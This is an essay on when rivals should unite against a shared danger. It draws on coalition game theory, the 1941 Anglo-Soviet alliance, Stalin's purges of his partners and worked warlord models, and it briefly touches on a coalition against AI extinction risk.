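# When rivals should unite against a common threat

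## The choice rivals face, and the terms for describing it

Rivals sometimes unite against a common threat, although they expect to be rivals again once it has passed. In 1937 the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, ten years into a civil war, agreed to stop fighting each other and resist the Japanese invasion together. Within about a year of Japan's surrender in 1945, they were back at full-scale war. By the end of 1949 the Communists held the mainland and the Nationalist government had fled to Taiwan.

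The problem has two stages. First, two rivals face a danger that could destroy them both. They can fight it together, which should improve their odds of survival, or each can fight it alone and keep its strength for itself. If they survive, they compete over what comes next. One view is that they should ally because survival comes first and the quarrel can wait. Another is that each rival should work out who will win the later contest before helping the other. A more cautious view is that they should wait until they have agreed on enforceable terms.

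### Coalitions for now and coalitions for later

Rivals are actors who want different long-run outcomes and can each gain at the other's expense. They face a common threat when each would rather see the other win than see the danger come about. A plague that would kill two rival kings is a common threat, but an invader who might leave one of them on his throne may not be. A coalition is a group of actors who coordinate their actions for a purpose while keeping their own goals and the power to leave.

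"Myopic coalition" is a handy label, though not a standard one, for a coalition formed only to meet the present danger, leaving open what its members will do to each other afterwards. Game theorists apply the word "myopic" to expectations. In *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025), agents are myopic when they judge a move by its immediate outcome and assume that nobody else will regroup in response. The nearest precedent for applying the word to coalitions is an objection the economist John Harsanyi made in 1974, which *The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2015) recounts. He objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set, one of the oldest solution concepts in the field, presumed coalitions to be myopic about their prospects.

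A three-party example from Bonifacio and colleagues shows how short-sighted choices can leave a party worse off. Any two parties can pair up, leaving the third alone. Party 1 prefers 3 to 2, party 2 prefers 1 to 3, and party 3 prefers 2 to 1, but each would take either partner over being left out. If 1 and 2 start out together, 1 gains at once by deserting to 3, which would otherwise be alone. But 3 then gains by deserting to 2, which leaves 1 alone and worse off than at the start. Party 2 then returns to 1, and the cycle repeats. No pairing lasts, although each desertion immediately benefits the party that makes it.

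A farsighted actor judges a coalition by the final outcome of the moves that follow it. Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* formalizes this idea for settings in which coalitions form freely and cannot make binding contracts. Before acting, a coalition's members consider that a second coalition may react, a third may react to the second, and so on without limit. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three ways a government might think about quitting a climate treaty. It can assume that the other signatories will carry on as before, which is the myopic view. It can assume that the whole treaty will collapse. Or it can work out which other countries would then leave or join, as the economists Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis proposed in 2006.

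A farsighted coalition is one whose members have worked out what moves are likely to follow and join anyway. It can still resemble a myopic one, since a farsighted actor may join a coalition that leaves the aftermath unsettled because it has concluded that the aftermath will probably be bearable. The actor is safer still in a self-enforcing coalition, where no subgroup is both able and willing to remove the other members.

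Diplomatic historians and political scientists have a term of their own, the alliance of convenience. *Strange Bedfellows* (Resnick 2010) uses it for security cooperation that ideological and geopolitical adversaries begin because a third party threatens them, and studies the American alliance with Iraq during the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88. The definition covers who the partners are and what brought them together, but it does not cover whether they have agreed on what happens afterwards, so an alliance of convenience may or may not be a myopic coalition. There is some reason to expect that it often will be. Resnick's later book, *Allies of Convenience* (2019), argues that American leaders negotiate less effectively with unfriendly autocracies than with friendly liberal states, and a government that bargains badly is unlikely to settle much in advance.

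### Four ideas from game theory

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard demonstration that a danger to both sides is not reason enough for both to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher tried out a game of this kind in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

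Two rival towns on a river can face a prisoner's dilemma. Repairing its stretch of the flood bank costs a town 3, and each repaired stretch is worth 2 to both towns. If both repair, each comes out 1 ahead (4 minus 3). If neither does, each stands at 0. If only one repairs, it loses 1 and its neighbour gains 2. Each town is therefore better off by 1 if it doesn't repair, whatever the other does. So neither repairs, and both end up worse off than if they had. Enjoying protection from a threat while leaving others to provide it is called free riding, and it doesn't require ill will between the towns. *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) finds the same structure in defence against a natural threat whenever the value of the defence is the sum of the players' efforts. Climate agreements also suffer from free riding. In the classic models that Grabisch and colleagues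 survey, typically only two or three countries join unless they get some further incentive.

In an assurance game, each player wants to cooperate if the other does, and otherwise does better by not cooperating. It is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau that Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes as a prototype of the social contract. In the passage, hunters can catch a deer only if each keeps to his post, and a passing hare may draw one of them away. A version in the magazine Schweizer Monat gives each hunter 4 if both hunt the stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 to anyone who waits for the stag alone. A hunter has no temptation to desert a partner who stays, since he would get 3 instead of 4. But only the hare is certain, so a hunter who doubts his partner may sensibly take it.

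The same danger can produce either game. If half a flood bank is useless, so that each town gets 5 when both stretches hold and nothing otherwise, then each town gains 2 when both repair, a town that repairs alone loses 3, and the towns are in an assurance game. Penalties can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If, under the original figures, a town is fined 2 for staying at home while its neighbour works, the free rider's gain drops from 2 to 0, which is less than the 1 it would get by helping. But a town that expects its neighbour to stay at home will still do the same. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) makes the general point that in the real world the standard solutions to prisoner's dilemmas lead to assurance games, in which people also find it hard to coordinate.

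Repetition is another common remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when the same players meet repeatedly, each can use its current move to reward or punish what the other did before. But suppose the two towns know that exactly three floods are coming. At the third flood, both shirk because nobody can punish them later. Both can foresee this at the second flood, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating and shirk then too. The same reasoning leads them to shirk at the first. Reasoning in this way from the last move to the first is called backward induction. The argument requires a last round that everyone knows about and players who each expect the other to reason all the way back to the first round, which are demanding conditions for real governments. Still, an alliance against a single enemy does have a last round, even if nobody knows when it will come.

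Backward induction also explains why a sincere promise may be worthless. Suppose a strong kingdom asks a weak one for its army against an invader and offers in return half of a border province worth 10. Once the invader is beaten, the strong kingdom could seize the other half at a cost of 2. It would end up with 8 if it broke its word, but only 5 if it kept it. The weak kingdom foresees this and keeps its army at home, although both kingdoms would have preferred the bargain to stand. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party would gain by breaking it later and cannot bind itself now. If seizing the other half cost 6, the strong kingdom would end up with only 4 by breaking its promise, so it would keep it.

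States face this problem constantly because no higher authority can make them keep their promises. Grabisch and colleagues cite Canada, which signed the Kyoto Protocol and later left it, and the United States, which left the Paris Agreement. In their worked example, making a country pay to leave can produce a larger stable coalition.

### A two-stage comparison

A small calculation brings these pieces together. It is an illustration with made-up numbers and estimates nothing about any real alliance.

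Give the catastrophe a value of 0, one's own preferred future a value of 1, and the rival's future a value of *u*. Assume that the two sides survive the danger together or perish together, and that after survival one of them prevails. One's own chance of prevailing is *s*. Survival is then worth

*s* + (1 − *s*)*u*

and the value of a course of action is the chance of survival multiplied by that sum. Ally if the product is higher together than apart.

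*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the same scale in a model of teams racing to build the first AI. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse an actor finds a rival's victory than its own, so *u* = 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as disaster, and above 1 it is worse. The paper mentions enmity above 1 but sets it aside, whereas an analysis of political and military rivals has to include it.

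Suppose first that the rival's future is poor but tolerable, with *u* = 0.2. If the actor and its rival stay apart, the chance of survival is 0.5 and the later contest is even (*s* = 0.5), so the total is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30. If they ally, the chance of survival rises to 0.8, but the alliance helps the rival more and *s* falls to 0.4. The total is then 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.416, so the actor should ally. Allying remains the better choice as long as *s* is above about 0.22, the point at which the total falls to 0.30.

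Now suppose the rival's future is as much worse than the catastrophe as the actor's own future is better than it, so that *u* = −1. If the rivals stay apart, the two possible victories cancel out and the total is 0. If they unite, the total is 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.16. The actor should therefore refuse to unite, and under the definition above it faces no common threat.

| | Chance of survival | *s* | Own side prevails | Rival prevails | Catastrophe | Total if *u* = 0.2 | Total if *u* = −1 |
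|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Together | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.416 | −0.16 |
| Together, at the break-even point for *u* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.45 |

The middle columns explain the totals. In the second row, the alliance lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.30, and most of that probability goes to the rival's chance of coming out on top. One's own chance also rises, from 0.25 to 0.32, because a later contest is more likely to take place, even though the odds in it are now less favourable.

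Whether to ally depends on three quantities, and most disputes about real alliances are over their size. One is *u*, the value an actor places on the rival's future. With the other figures unchanged, the actor should join if *u* is above roughly −0.3 and stay out if it is below. Even an actor who mildly prefers the catastrophe to the rival's victory should therefore join, because joining improves its own chance of winning. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that *u* is fixed, when a rival that wins narrowly may have to compromise more than one that wins with most of the power.

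The alliance also affects who holds power later. Once *s* drops below about 0.31, joining lowers the actor's own chance of ending on top, and it allies only because it can tolerate the rival. The rival gains much more from the alliance. With the same tastes and a 0.6 chance of prevailing, its total rises from 0.30 apart to 0.544 together. It could promise to give up part of that advantage to keep a reluctant partner, but the commitment problem arises again because it might not honour the promise after victory.

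Finally, the figure of 0.8 assumes that the partner will do its part. Suppose it holds back to save its strength, so the chance of survival stays at 0.5 and the ally who did the fighting has only a 0.2 chance in the later contest. That ally's total is 0.18, well below the 0.30 it would have had alone. The partner gets 0.42, less than the 0.544 it would have had by helping, so it has no reason to cheat and the two are in an assurance game. If holding back had cut the chance of survival only to 0.7, the partner would have got 0.588 and done better by cheating. Trust is the probability one actor assigns to the other cooperating when it could exploit instead, and alliance makes sense only above some threshold of trust. A rival can try to raise that probability with a costly signal, an act that a trustworthy actor can bear but an exploiter would find too burdensome to imitate.

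Rivalry between partners can, in theory, reduce shirking. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler 2019) models "competitive coalitions", in which each member weighs its distrust of its ally against the external danger. In the model, rivalry inside the alliance leads members to commit more resources to the fight and free ride less, which makes the alliance more likely to win. This result concerns effort against the enemy and does not show what the members will do with those resources once the enemy is gone.

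## The case for uniting first and quarrelling later

The case for uniting first starts from the fact that people need to survive to achieve almost any other goal, so rivals who agree on nothing else have a reason to agree on survival. A king who wants to convert his neighbours and a king who wants only to be left alone will both fail if a plague empties their kingdoms.

Rivals can also usually postpone a quarrel. If the two kings put off their dispute over a border province until the plague has passed, either can still fight for it later, though perhaps on worse terms. But there may be nobody left to hold the province if they put off dealing with the plague.

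An alliance that greatly improves an actor's chance of survival can be worth joining even if it weakens the actor's later position. On the scale used above, suppose each king has a 0.1 chance of surviving alone and a 0.5 chance with the other's help, and that the two would have equal chances in the later contest if they stayed apart. If a king thinks his rival's victory is worth nothing, no better than the plague, he is no worse off when the alliance cuts his chance of prevailing from 0.5 to 0.1, since 0.5 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.5. If the rival's victory is worth 0.2 to him, he should join even if he is certain to lose the later contest, because joining gives him 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while staying apart gives him 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.06.

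A mild danger justifies much less. If the alliance raises the chance of survival only from 0.90 to 0.95, a king who sees no value in his rival's victory should refuse if joining would reduce his chance of prevailing below about 0.47. The argument is therefore strongest when the threat is severe and the partner's help would greatly reduce it.

The same reasoning is an argument against setting conditions for membership. Suppose that 70 per cent of possible partners would accept any given extra condition, and that their opinions on different conditions are unrelated. One condition leaves 70 per cent of them, three leave 34 per cent and five leave 17 per cent. Real opinions are correlated, so the numbers would fall more slowly, but the members who stayed would tend to come from one camp. Losing the other camp matters a great deal if it can cause the danger, but may not matter if the remaining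 camp is strong enough to deal with the danger by itself.

### What makes a state threatening

Governments have often behaved roughly as this argument recommends. The political scientist Stephen Walt proposed an explanation in a 1985 article and developed it in his book *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). In the older balance-of-power theory, states combine against whichever of them is becoming too strong. Walt argued in his balance-of-threat theory that they combine against whichever looks most dangerous, which depends on its total resources (such as population and wealth), how close it is, how well equipped it is to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This helps explain why, during the Cold War, more states allied with the United States than with the weaker Soviet Union. Most of them thought the United States meant them less harm.

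A threatened state can balance, by allying with others against the source of the danger, or bandwagon, by siding with that source to gain safety or a share of the spoils. Italy did much the same as the latter in June 1940, when it entered the war on Germany's side as France was collapsing. Walt expected threatened states usually to balance, because a state that bandwagons puts itself at the mercy of a stronger power whose intentions may change, while a state that joins the weaker side has allies who need it and have to listen to it. He made an exception for very weak states, which add little to a defensive coalition and may fall before help arrives.

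In his 1987 book, Walt studied some three dozen alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning and that shared threats explained the alliances better than shared ideology did. Pan-Arabism, the movement to unite the Arab states, even set its followers against each other, since only one government could lead a united Arab nation. If Walt is right, rivals can work together without agreeing on goals, and such agreement will not necessarily keep them together.

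The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from one region in a period when two superpowers were competing to offer protection, which made balancing unusually easy. It is also hard to measure how threatened a government felt without looking at whom it allied with, which makes the theory harder to refute than it should be. Finally, how states behave is only indirect evidence of how they should behave.

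Still, Britain's decision to side with the Soviet Union in June 1941 fits the theory well. The Soviet Union had roughly twice Germany's population and a government committed in principle to overthrowing capitalism. But the German army was just across the Channel in France, and German aircraft had spent the winter bombing British cities, while the Soviet Union had no comparable means of attacking Britain.

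On the evening of 22 June, the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Winston Churchill promised British help in a broadcast. He said Britain had a single aim, to destroy Hitler and the Nazi regime. *Britain's One Aim*, a newspaper report of the speech, gives the rule he drew from it, that Britain would aid anyone who fought Hitler and treat anyone who marched with him as an enemy. Hitler, he argued, wanted to finish with Russia quickly so that he could turn on Britain before the United States intervened. "The Russian danger is therefore our danger," Defense Media Network quotes him as saying. The former British Communist leader J. T. Murphy quotes his offer of whatever technical or economic assistance Britain could provide and the Soviet government could use.

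Churchill openly stood by his twenty-five years of opposition to Communism. "I will unsay no word that I have spoken about it," he said in his broadcast, quoted in *Churchill and the Two 'Evil Empires'* (2002). According to that article, the broadcast has coloured how most historians and biographers see the years before and after 1941. Churchill was speaking publicly, within hours of the invasion, so the speech is better evidence of the case he wanted to make than of everything he thought.

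Churchill asked for no reform of Soviet rule and no settlement of post-war borders. In the agreement signed on 12 July, the two governments promised to help each other and not to make a separate peace. This was clearly a myopic coalition, although an unusually easy one to enter. The Red Army was already fighting for its country's survival, so Churchill had little reason to worry that it would hold back and leave the fighting to Britain. He did have to worry that Stalin would again make terms with Hitler, which the second promise addressed.

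### When a shared threat is not enough

Two years earlier the same governments had failed to ally. A press photograph of 25 May 1939, reproduced with *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (Haas, 2021), shows the British and French foreign ministers in Geneva with the Soviet ambassador to London. According to its caption, the three governments had negotiated a pact of mutual assistance. No pact followed, and in August Stalin signed a treaty with Hitler.

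In *Frenemies* (2022), the political scientist Mark Haas asks why ideological enemies who face the same danger sometimes ally and just as often do not. The military threat pushes them together while ideology pulls them apart, and he argues that the outcome depends on two things, one of which is regime vulnerability, or how exposed a state is to major ideological change at home. A government that feels secure can treat an ideological enemy abroad simply as a source of soldiers. One that fears revolution has to worry that the alliance will make the enemy's ideas respectable and encourage its followers at home. French conservatives had this worry in the 1930s because France had a large Communist party.

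The other factor is how far apart the states are ideologically. With at least three states involved, counting the common enemy, a government has to compare its distance from a potential ally with its distance from the enemy. A conservative who finds Communism more alien than fascism has a reason to hesitate before allying with Moscow, even when the fascist army is geographically closer.

Haas compares three cases. Britain and France never formed an alliance with the Soviet Union between 1933 and 1939. China and the United States opened relations in 1972, when the Soviet Union was their common adversary, but did not form an alliance until the end of the decade. Turkey and Israel were allies until 2009–10. Three cases can show how ideology blocks or breaks an alliance, but not how often it does so. Haas also lists other such partnerships. One list covers superpower alliances in the Middle East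 from 1955 to 1979, the same region and period Walt had used to argue that ideology matters less than threat.

Someone who favours uniting first can treat the 1930s as a warning. Britain and France were in the position the argument describes, and they went to war in September 1939 without the Soviet Union, the one ally that could have forced Germany to fight on two fronts from the start. But ideology was not the only obstacle to an alliance, since Poland refused to let the Red Army cross its territory and Hitler could offer Stalin land that the democracies could not. It is also hard to say whether a pact would have deterred Hitler. Haas's account does show that "survive first" is less simple advice than it sounds, because a government that a revolution might overthrow can reasonably count its partner's ideology among the threats to its survival.

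Evan Resnick's *Allies of Convenience* (2019), the other book-length study, examines partnerships that did form. Resnick argues that the United States has allied with unsavoury dictatorships when it wanted to stop a more urgent threat. One chapter, *The U.S. Alliance with the People's Republic of China, 1971–1989*, covers the longest of these partnerships. Others cover Pakistan in 1981–88, Iraq in 1982–88 and, for comparison, a friendly liberal ally, Britain in 1950–53. Because all four alliances went ahead, they provide little evidence about when a threatened government will refuse one, but they are more useful for understanding the drawbacks of allying with an adversary.

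Two common theories imply that Washington should have bargained well with such partners. Neorealists explain bargains by relative power, and the United States was much the stronger party. Theorists of two-level games, in which leaders negotiate at home and abroad at once, add that a president constrained by Congress can credibly refuse to concede more. Resnick, a neoclassical realist, expects the same constraints to have the opposite effect. He argues that a president who has allied with a dictator must stop domestic opponents from wrecking the policy. According to Yeshiva University's summary, *Resnick Publishes Essay in International Security*, this leads American leaders to ignore the ally's misbehaviour and oversell cosmetic concessions. Resnick finds that this explanation fits the Iraqi case better than the other two.

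If he is right, part of the harm comes from how leaders justify the alliance at home, which favours Churchill's approach. A leader who has said from the start that the partner is odious, and that the help has one purpose, has less reason to cover up the partner's next offence. Some of the harm would remain, because a leader who badly needs an ally will be slow to quarrel with it whatever he has told the public.

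Evidence from armed groups also suggests that ideology still matters when groups face a clear common enemy, such as a government trying to crush them. Blair, Chenoweth and colleagues (2022), in *Honor Among Thieves*, assembled data on relations between militant organizations from 1950 to 2016. Groups facing state repression were more likely to keep up material cooperation if they shared an ideology, and especially if they shared a religion. However, the finding is about which partnerships last, and a partnership that breaks up early may still have been worth having.

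### Whether strengthening an enemy is always a loss

John Wentworth's short story "Working With Monsters", posted on the forum LessWrong in 2021, takes the disagreement between partners to an extreme. The narrator wakes from cryonic freezing to find the world ruined by a "scissor statement", an idea borrowed from another writer's earlier story. A scissor statement divides people so sharply that each side finds its own answer obvious and regards the other side as monstrous. The narrator's two rescuers, Judge and Red, put such a question to him, with "blue" and "green" as the possible answers. He says blue at once. Judge is also a blue, but Red is a green, and when the narrator learns this he wants to attack Red. Judge stops him. She disagrees with Red as strongly as the narrator does, but she works with Red because both of them do better than they would by fighting.

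Wentworth never tells the reader what the question was, so the reader cannot escape the problem by deciding that one side is right. But the story assumes that both partners gain from the arrangement, which the commenter p s carter disputed. Carter argued that a partner's values matter because people act on them. If one group wants biscuits for everyone and another wants cookies for everyone, their dispute is only verbal, and they should not let anyone turn it into a fight. But if the second group wants all the biscuits for itself, it will later use any power you give it against you. Carter's historical example was the Spanish Civil War, in which the anarchists went along with the communists' demands while the communists courted businesses that were also funding the fascists. Carter thought the concessions weakened both groups and helped Franco.

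One reply in the discussion was that the objection assumes a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Two players in such a game have nothing to cooperate about, but three players cannot all be in that position towards each other. If everything that helps the fascists hurts both the anarchists and the communists, those two can gain by working together, even if each would like to destroy the other. The anarchists may have thought a communist victory less bad than a fascist one. Carter answered that an anarchist who helps to choose the next ruler has already given up on anarchy.

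The reply is correct but limited. With three players, some pair always has a reason to cooperate, but that pair can change and may not include a given player. The reply also doesn't remove carter's loss, which is the fall in *s* in the two-stage comparison and has to be offset by the gain in survival. Carter's last point is harder to answer. Someone who values every ruler's victory at nothing sees the rival's victory as no better than the catastrophe, and so loses most of the reason to take sides.

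### Annihilation and ideological defeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), apply the argument to human extinction, which would leave rivals nothing to contest later. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they respond to people who would rather campaign against AI in general, including AI art and robotic weapons, because the message would be simpler. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would drive away allies they need. They argue that a coalition against extinction should be open to anyone who opposes extinction. They expect it to fall apart if members refuse to work with people who disagree about AI art or drone warfare, or if joining means accepting a long list of loosely related positions. They encourage people to pursue other causes separately, but think none should be packaged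 with the effort to prevent extinction.

Their precedent is the Cold War. East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear annihilation and ideological defeat as "different in kind". The West preferred a lower risk of nuclear war even if the East remained a threat, and the East could reason the same way. So the two sides set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and worked together on nonproliferation treaties, while remaining enemies.

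"Different in kind" can be read too strictly. If it meant that any reduction in the risk of annihilation outweighed any ideological loss, the West should have surrendered as soon as surrender made nuclear war slightly less likely. In the earlier notation, that reading sets the value of the rival's future at 1, so that only survival counts. Neither side behaved that way. For most of the Cold War, NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if it could not otherwise stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so it accepted some risk of annihilation to avoid defeat.

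The argument for a large coalition requires only that each side would rather live with the other than die with it. The hotline and the treaties are good evidence of this preference, but weaker evidence that cooperation prevented nuclear war. Luck and deterrence may have played a large part, and people can only look back and judge if they survived.

The Cold War measures also required each side to give up rather little. A telephone or teleprinter link does not help either side conquer Europe, but the tanks Britain supplied to the Soviet Union to stop the German army could later be used for other purposes. The case for ignoring every other disagreement is easiest to accept when both rivals only have to restrain themselves, and it needs more support when one has to arm the other.

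### Which threats and which partners

Putting survival before everything else seems to justify working with anyone. One comment on Wentworth's story asks about working with a serial killer, who may live to kill again because of the help. The answer has to come from the argument itself, which does not justify working with bad people in every case.

The argument for uniting first applies only to a danger that each rival considers worse than the other's victory, and only when that danger is too pressing to leave until their quarrel is over. Many alliances that governments have defended as necessary fail this test. Iran could not have destroyed the United States in the 1980s, whatever the outcome of its war with Iraq, so Washington did not need to help Saddam Hussein in order to survive, though it may have had other reasons to do so. China's partnership with the United States comes closer to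 passing, since both faced a Soviet Union with a large nuclear arsenal.

The partner must make a real difference to the danger. If a coalition can meet the threat without the serial killer, including him achieves nothing and the ordinary reasons for locking him up still apply. He must also be working against the threat. Stalin failed this condition until 21 June 1941, because he was sending Hitler oil and grain under their trade agreements. He met it on 22 June, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union, though he was no better a man and Churchill did not claim that he was.

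The terms of cooperation should be equally narrow. Partners owe each other the help that the danger calls for and a promise not to desert while it lasts, but not praise, silence about crimes, or support in unrelated disputes. Churchill did not change his opinion of Communism, and the If Anyone Builds It supplement leaves allies free to campaign for whatever else they care about.

The most demanding condition is that the partner must not intend to exterminate its ally if it wins. Rivals can postpone a quarrel over a province or a form of government if they expect to survive to resume it. Postponement makes no sense for an actor whose partner means to exterminate it, because the partner's victory would itself be a catastrophe. The case for uniting first therefore excludes such partners, but it offers no way to recognize them in advance, and they have good reason to hide their plans until the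 common enemy is gone.

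## The case for looking at who wins afterwards

Beating a common enemy changes the balance of power among the victors. A weak actor that helps a strong one destroy a third may remove the only check on the strong one. People who worry about this think an actor should work out who will hold power once the enemy is gone, and join the coalition only if it can accept that outcome.

In 1923, when Lenin was dying, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev joined Joseph Stalin to stop Leon Trotsky from taking Lenin's place. The alliance worked, but Stalin then turned on his partners. They went to Trotsky for help in 1926, but he had already lost most of his influence. By the end of that year Stalin had forced all three out of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and in 1936 he had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot.

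### A model of partners who can remove each other

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this kind of danger in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each actor has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. A strong enough subgroup can permanently remove everyone else, and those it removes lose everything. Promises are not binding, so a weak actor cannot rely on its partners' oaths for protection. When the removals stop, the remaining actors divide a prize, such as state revenue, in proportion to their power.

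A subgroup is "winning" if its power exceeds a fraction α of the whole coalition's power, where α is at least one half and less than 1. Under majority rule, α is one half.

You can work out who ends up in power by starting with the smallest groups and working upwards. A single actor is stable because nobody is left to remove it. A pair is stable if neither member is strong enough to remove the other. Each larger group can then be checked using the results for smaller ones. If it contains no subgroup that is both winning and stable, it is self-enforcing and keeps all its members. If it contains several, the one with the least total power takes over, because each of its members gets a larger share there than in any other available coalition and together they are strong enough to enforce it.

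A winning subgroup poses no danger if it would remove one of its own members after its victory, because that member can foresee this and refuse to take part.

If two warlords have 3 and 4 units of power, they cannot last as a pair under majority rule. The stronger one has more than half of their combined power, so he removes the weaker one. Only a pair with equal power would be stable.

When Five joins them, the total strength is 12, and any two of the warlords can remove the third. But the stronger of those two will then remove the weaker. Three should therefore refuse to help Four remove Five, even though Five is the strongest, because Five's presence stops Four from removing Three. All three stay, and Three keeps a quarter of the prize.

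If Ten joins Three, Four and Five, the total is 22 and Ten falls just short of the majority he needs to rule alone. The other three have 12 between them, enough to remove him, and they already know they can live together afterwards, so they should unite against him.

When the warlords are Two, Four, Seven and Ten, the other three remove the weakest instead. Two, Four and Seven could beat Ten with 13 of the 23 units, but Seven would then hold more than half of what was left and would remove the other two. Four, Seven and Ten can keep each other in check because any two of them outweigh the third. They don't need Two, so they remove him and share his part.

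Two survives if Ten grows to Twelve. Four and Seven have only 11 together, too little to hold off Twelve, but with Two they have 13. No stable subgroup can now remove anyone, so all four stay. The strongest warlord's growth has made the weakest safer, because Four and Seven now need him.

| Warlords | More than half is more than | Who stays | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | 4 | Four outweighs Three |
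| 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 3, 4, 5 | Every pair could win, but no pair would last |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 11 | 3, 4, 5 | The three can beat Ten and then live together |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 11.5 | 4, 7, 10 | The three are balanced without Two |
| 2, 4, 7, 12 | 12.5 | 2, 4, 7, 12 | Four and Seven need Two to hold off Twelve |

The warlords Three, Four and Five can defeat the stronger Ten only if all three join, and the same is true of Two, Four and Seven against Twelve. Someone who thinks only about the present danger would tell both groups to attack. But if Two and Four look ahead, they should stay out, because Seven would remove them after the victory. Five could not do that to Three and Four.

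The model also counts against very large coalitions. Under majority rule, adding one newcomer to a self-enforcing coalition makes it unstable unless the newcomer and the old members are exactly equal in power, because the stronger side can remove the other. This need not contradict the advice to keep a coalition as large as possible, since that advice was about a political campaign, whose members can quit or denounce each other but cannot seize each other's share by force.

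### How sensitive the answer is

Requiring more than a bare majority to remove an actor doesn't necessarily make weak actors safer. Attackers then need a bigger advantage, as they might if defenders held fortresses. But in the model a higher threshold also makes pairs more stable, and a stable pair can safely gang up on someone else. Applying the same rules to Three, Four and Five at different thresholds gives the following results.

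| Share of power needed for removal (α) | Who goes |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | Nobody |
| 0.575 | Five |
| 0.60 | Three |
| 0.65 | Four |
| 0.70 | Three |
| 0.80 | Nobody |

At a threshold of 0.575, Four can no longer remove Three once they are alone, because he has only 57.1 per cent of their joint power. Three can therefore safely help Four remove Five, since together they have 58.3 per cent of the total, which is just enough. At 0.60 they are too weak to remove Five, and Four and Five remove Three instead.

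Three's best choice changes when the threshold moves by a few percentage points, and no government knows the balance of forces that precisely. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing allies by working out the aftermath. The general lesson, that a weak actor should be wary of destroying whatever restrains its partner, is more believable than any particular forecast of who will survive.

### Short-sighted and farsighted allies

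Under majority rule, a myopic Three would help Four at once, because his share of the prize would rise from 3/12 to 3/7 and he would not consider what Four would do next. For actors who look ahead, Chwe proposes a solution called the largest consistent set. Roughly, an outcome belongs to the set if any group that departs from it could end up, after further moves, at another outcome in the set where at least one of the group's members is no better off. That member has a reason not to join the move. The test is lenient because one possible bad ending is enough to deter a move, however unlikely that ending is.

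Looking ahead can also help rivals cooperate. *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Suzuki and Muto, 2000) applies Chwe's concept to the game that the two river towns faced. If both towns are repairing their banks, a town that stops gains for a while, but its neighbour then stops too and both end up worse off. A farsighted town therefore keeps repairing. If neither town is repairing, a town that starts alone loses and gives its neighbour no reason to follow. So both situations are stable when the towns act independently, but only mutual repair is stable when they can also act together. The result depends on each town being able to respond before the outcome is settled, which is often impossible in war.

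Patience matters as well as foresight. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that juntas tend to end in one man's rule, as the members keep joining forces to remove one another until one is left. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin replied in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009) that a junta can last if its members care enough about the future, because each fears that the first removal will lead to his own, but that impatient members behave as Tullock predicted.

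The warlord example shows how impatient a member has to be for helping to be worthwhile. If Three refuses to help Four, he gets a quarter of the prize every year. If he helps, he gets 3/7 for one year and then nothing. If δ is how much he values next year's prize compared with this year's, refusing is worth 0.25/(1 − δ) to him and helping is worth 3/7. He should therefore refuse if δ is above 5/12 (about 0.42) and help if it is below.

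A value below 0.42 can be reasonable. A warlord who thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of dying within the year, whatever he does, has good reason to discount next year's prize that heavily. A grave enough danger can therefore lead a farsighted actor to make the same choice as a shortsighted one.

### Evidence that strength puts partners off

If weak actors look ahead, a strong actor should find it hard to recruit them unless it can commit to sharing the gains. Ke, Morath and colleagues tested this in the laboratory in *Too Big to Prevail* (2021). One strong player and three weak ones divided a sum of money, and a coalition needed more than half of the votes to win. In some sessions the players agreed on the coalition and the division together. In others they formed the coalition first and divided the money later, and the division needed more than two thirds of the votes inside the coalition.

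Suppose each weak player has 10 votes and the strong one has 15. If the strong player pairs with a weak one, neither has two thirds of their 25 votes, so both must agree and the weak player can expect about half the money. That is more than the third it could expect from a coalition of all the weak players. But if the strong player has 25 votes, it holds more than two thirds of the pair's 35 and can take everything, so the weak players do better with each other.

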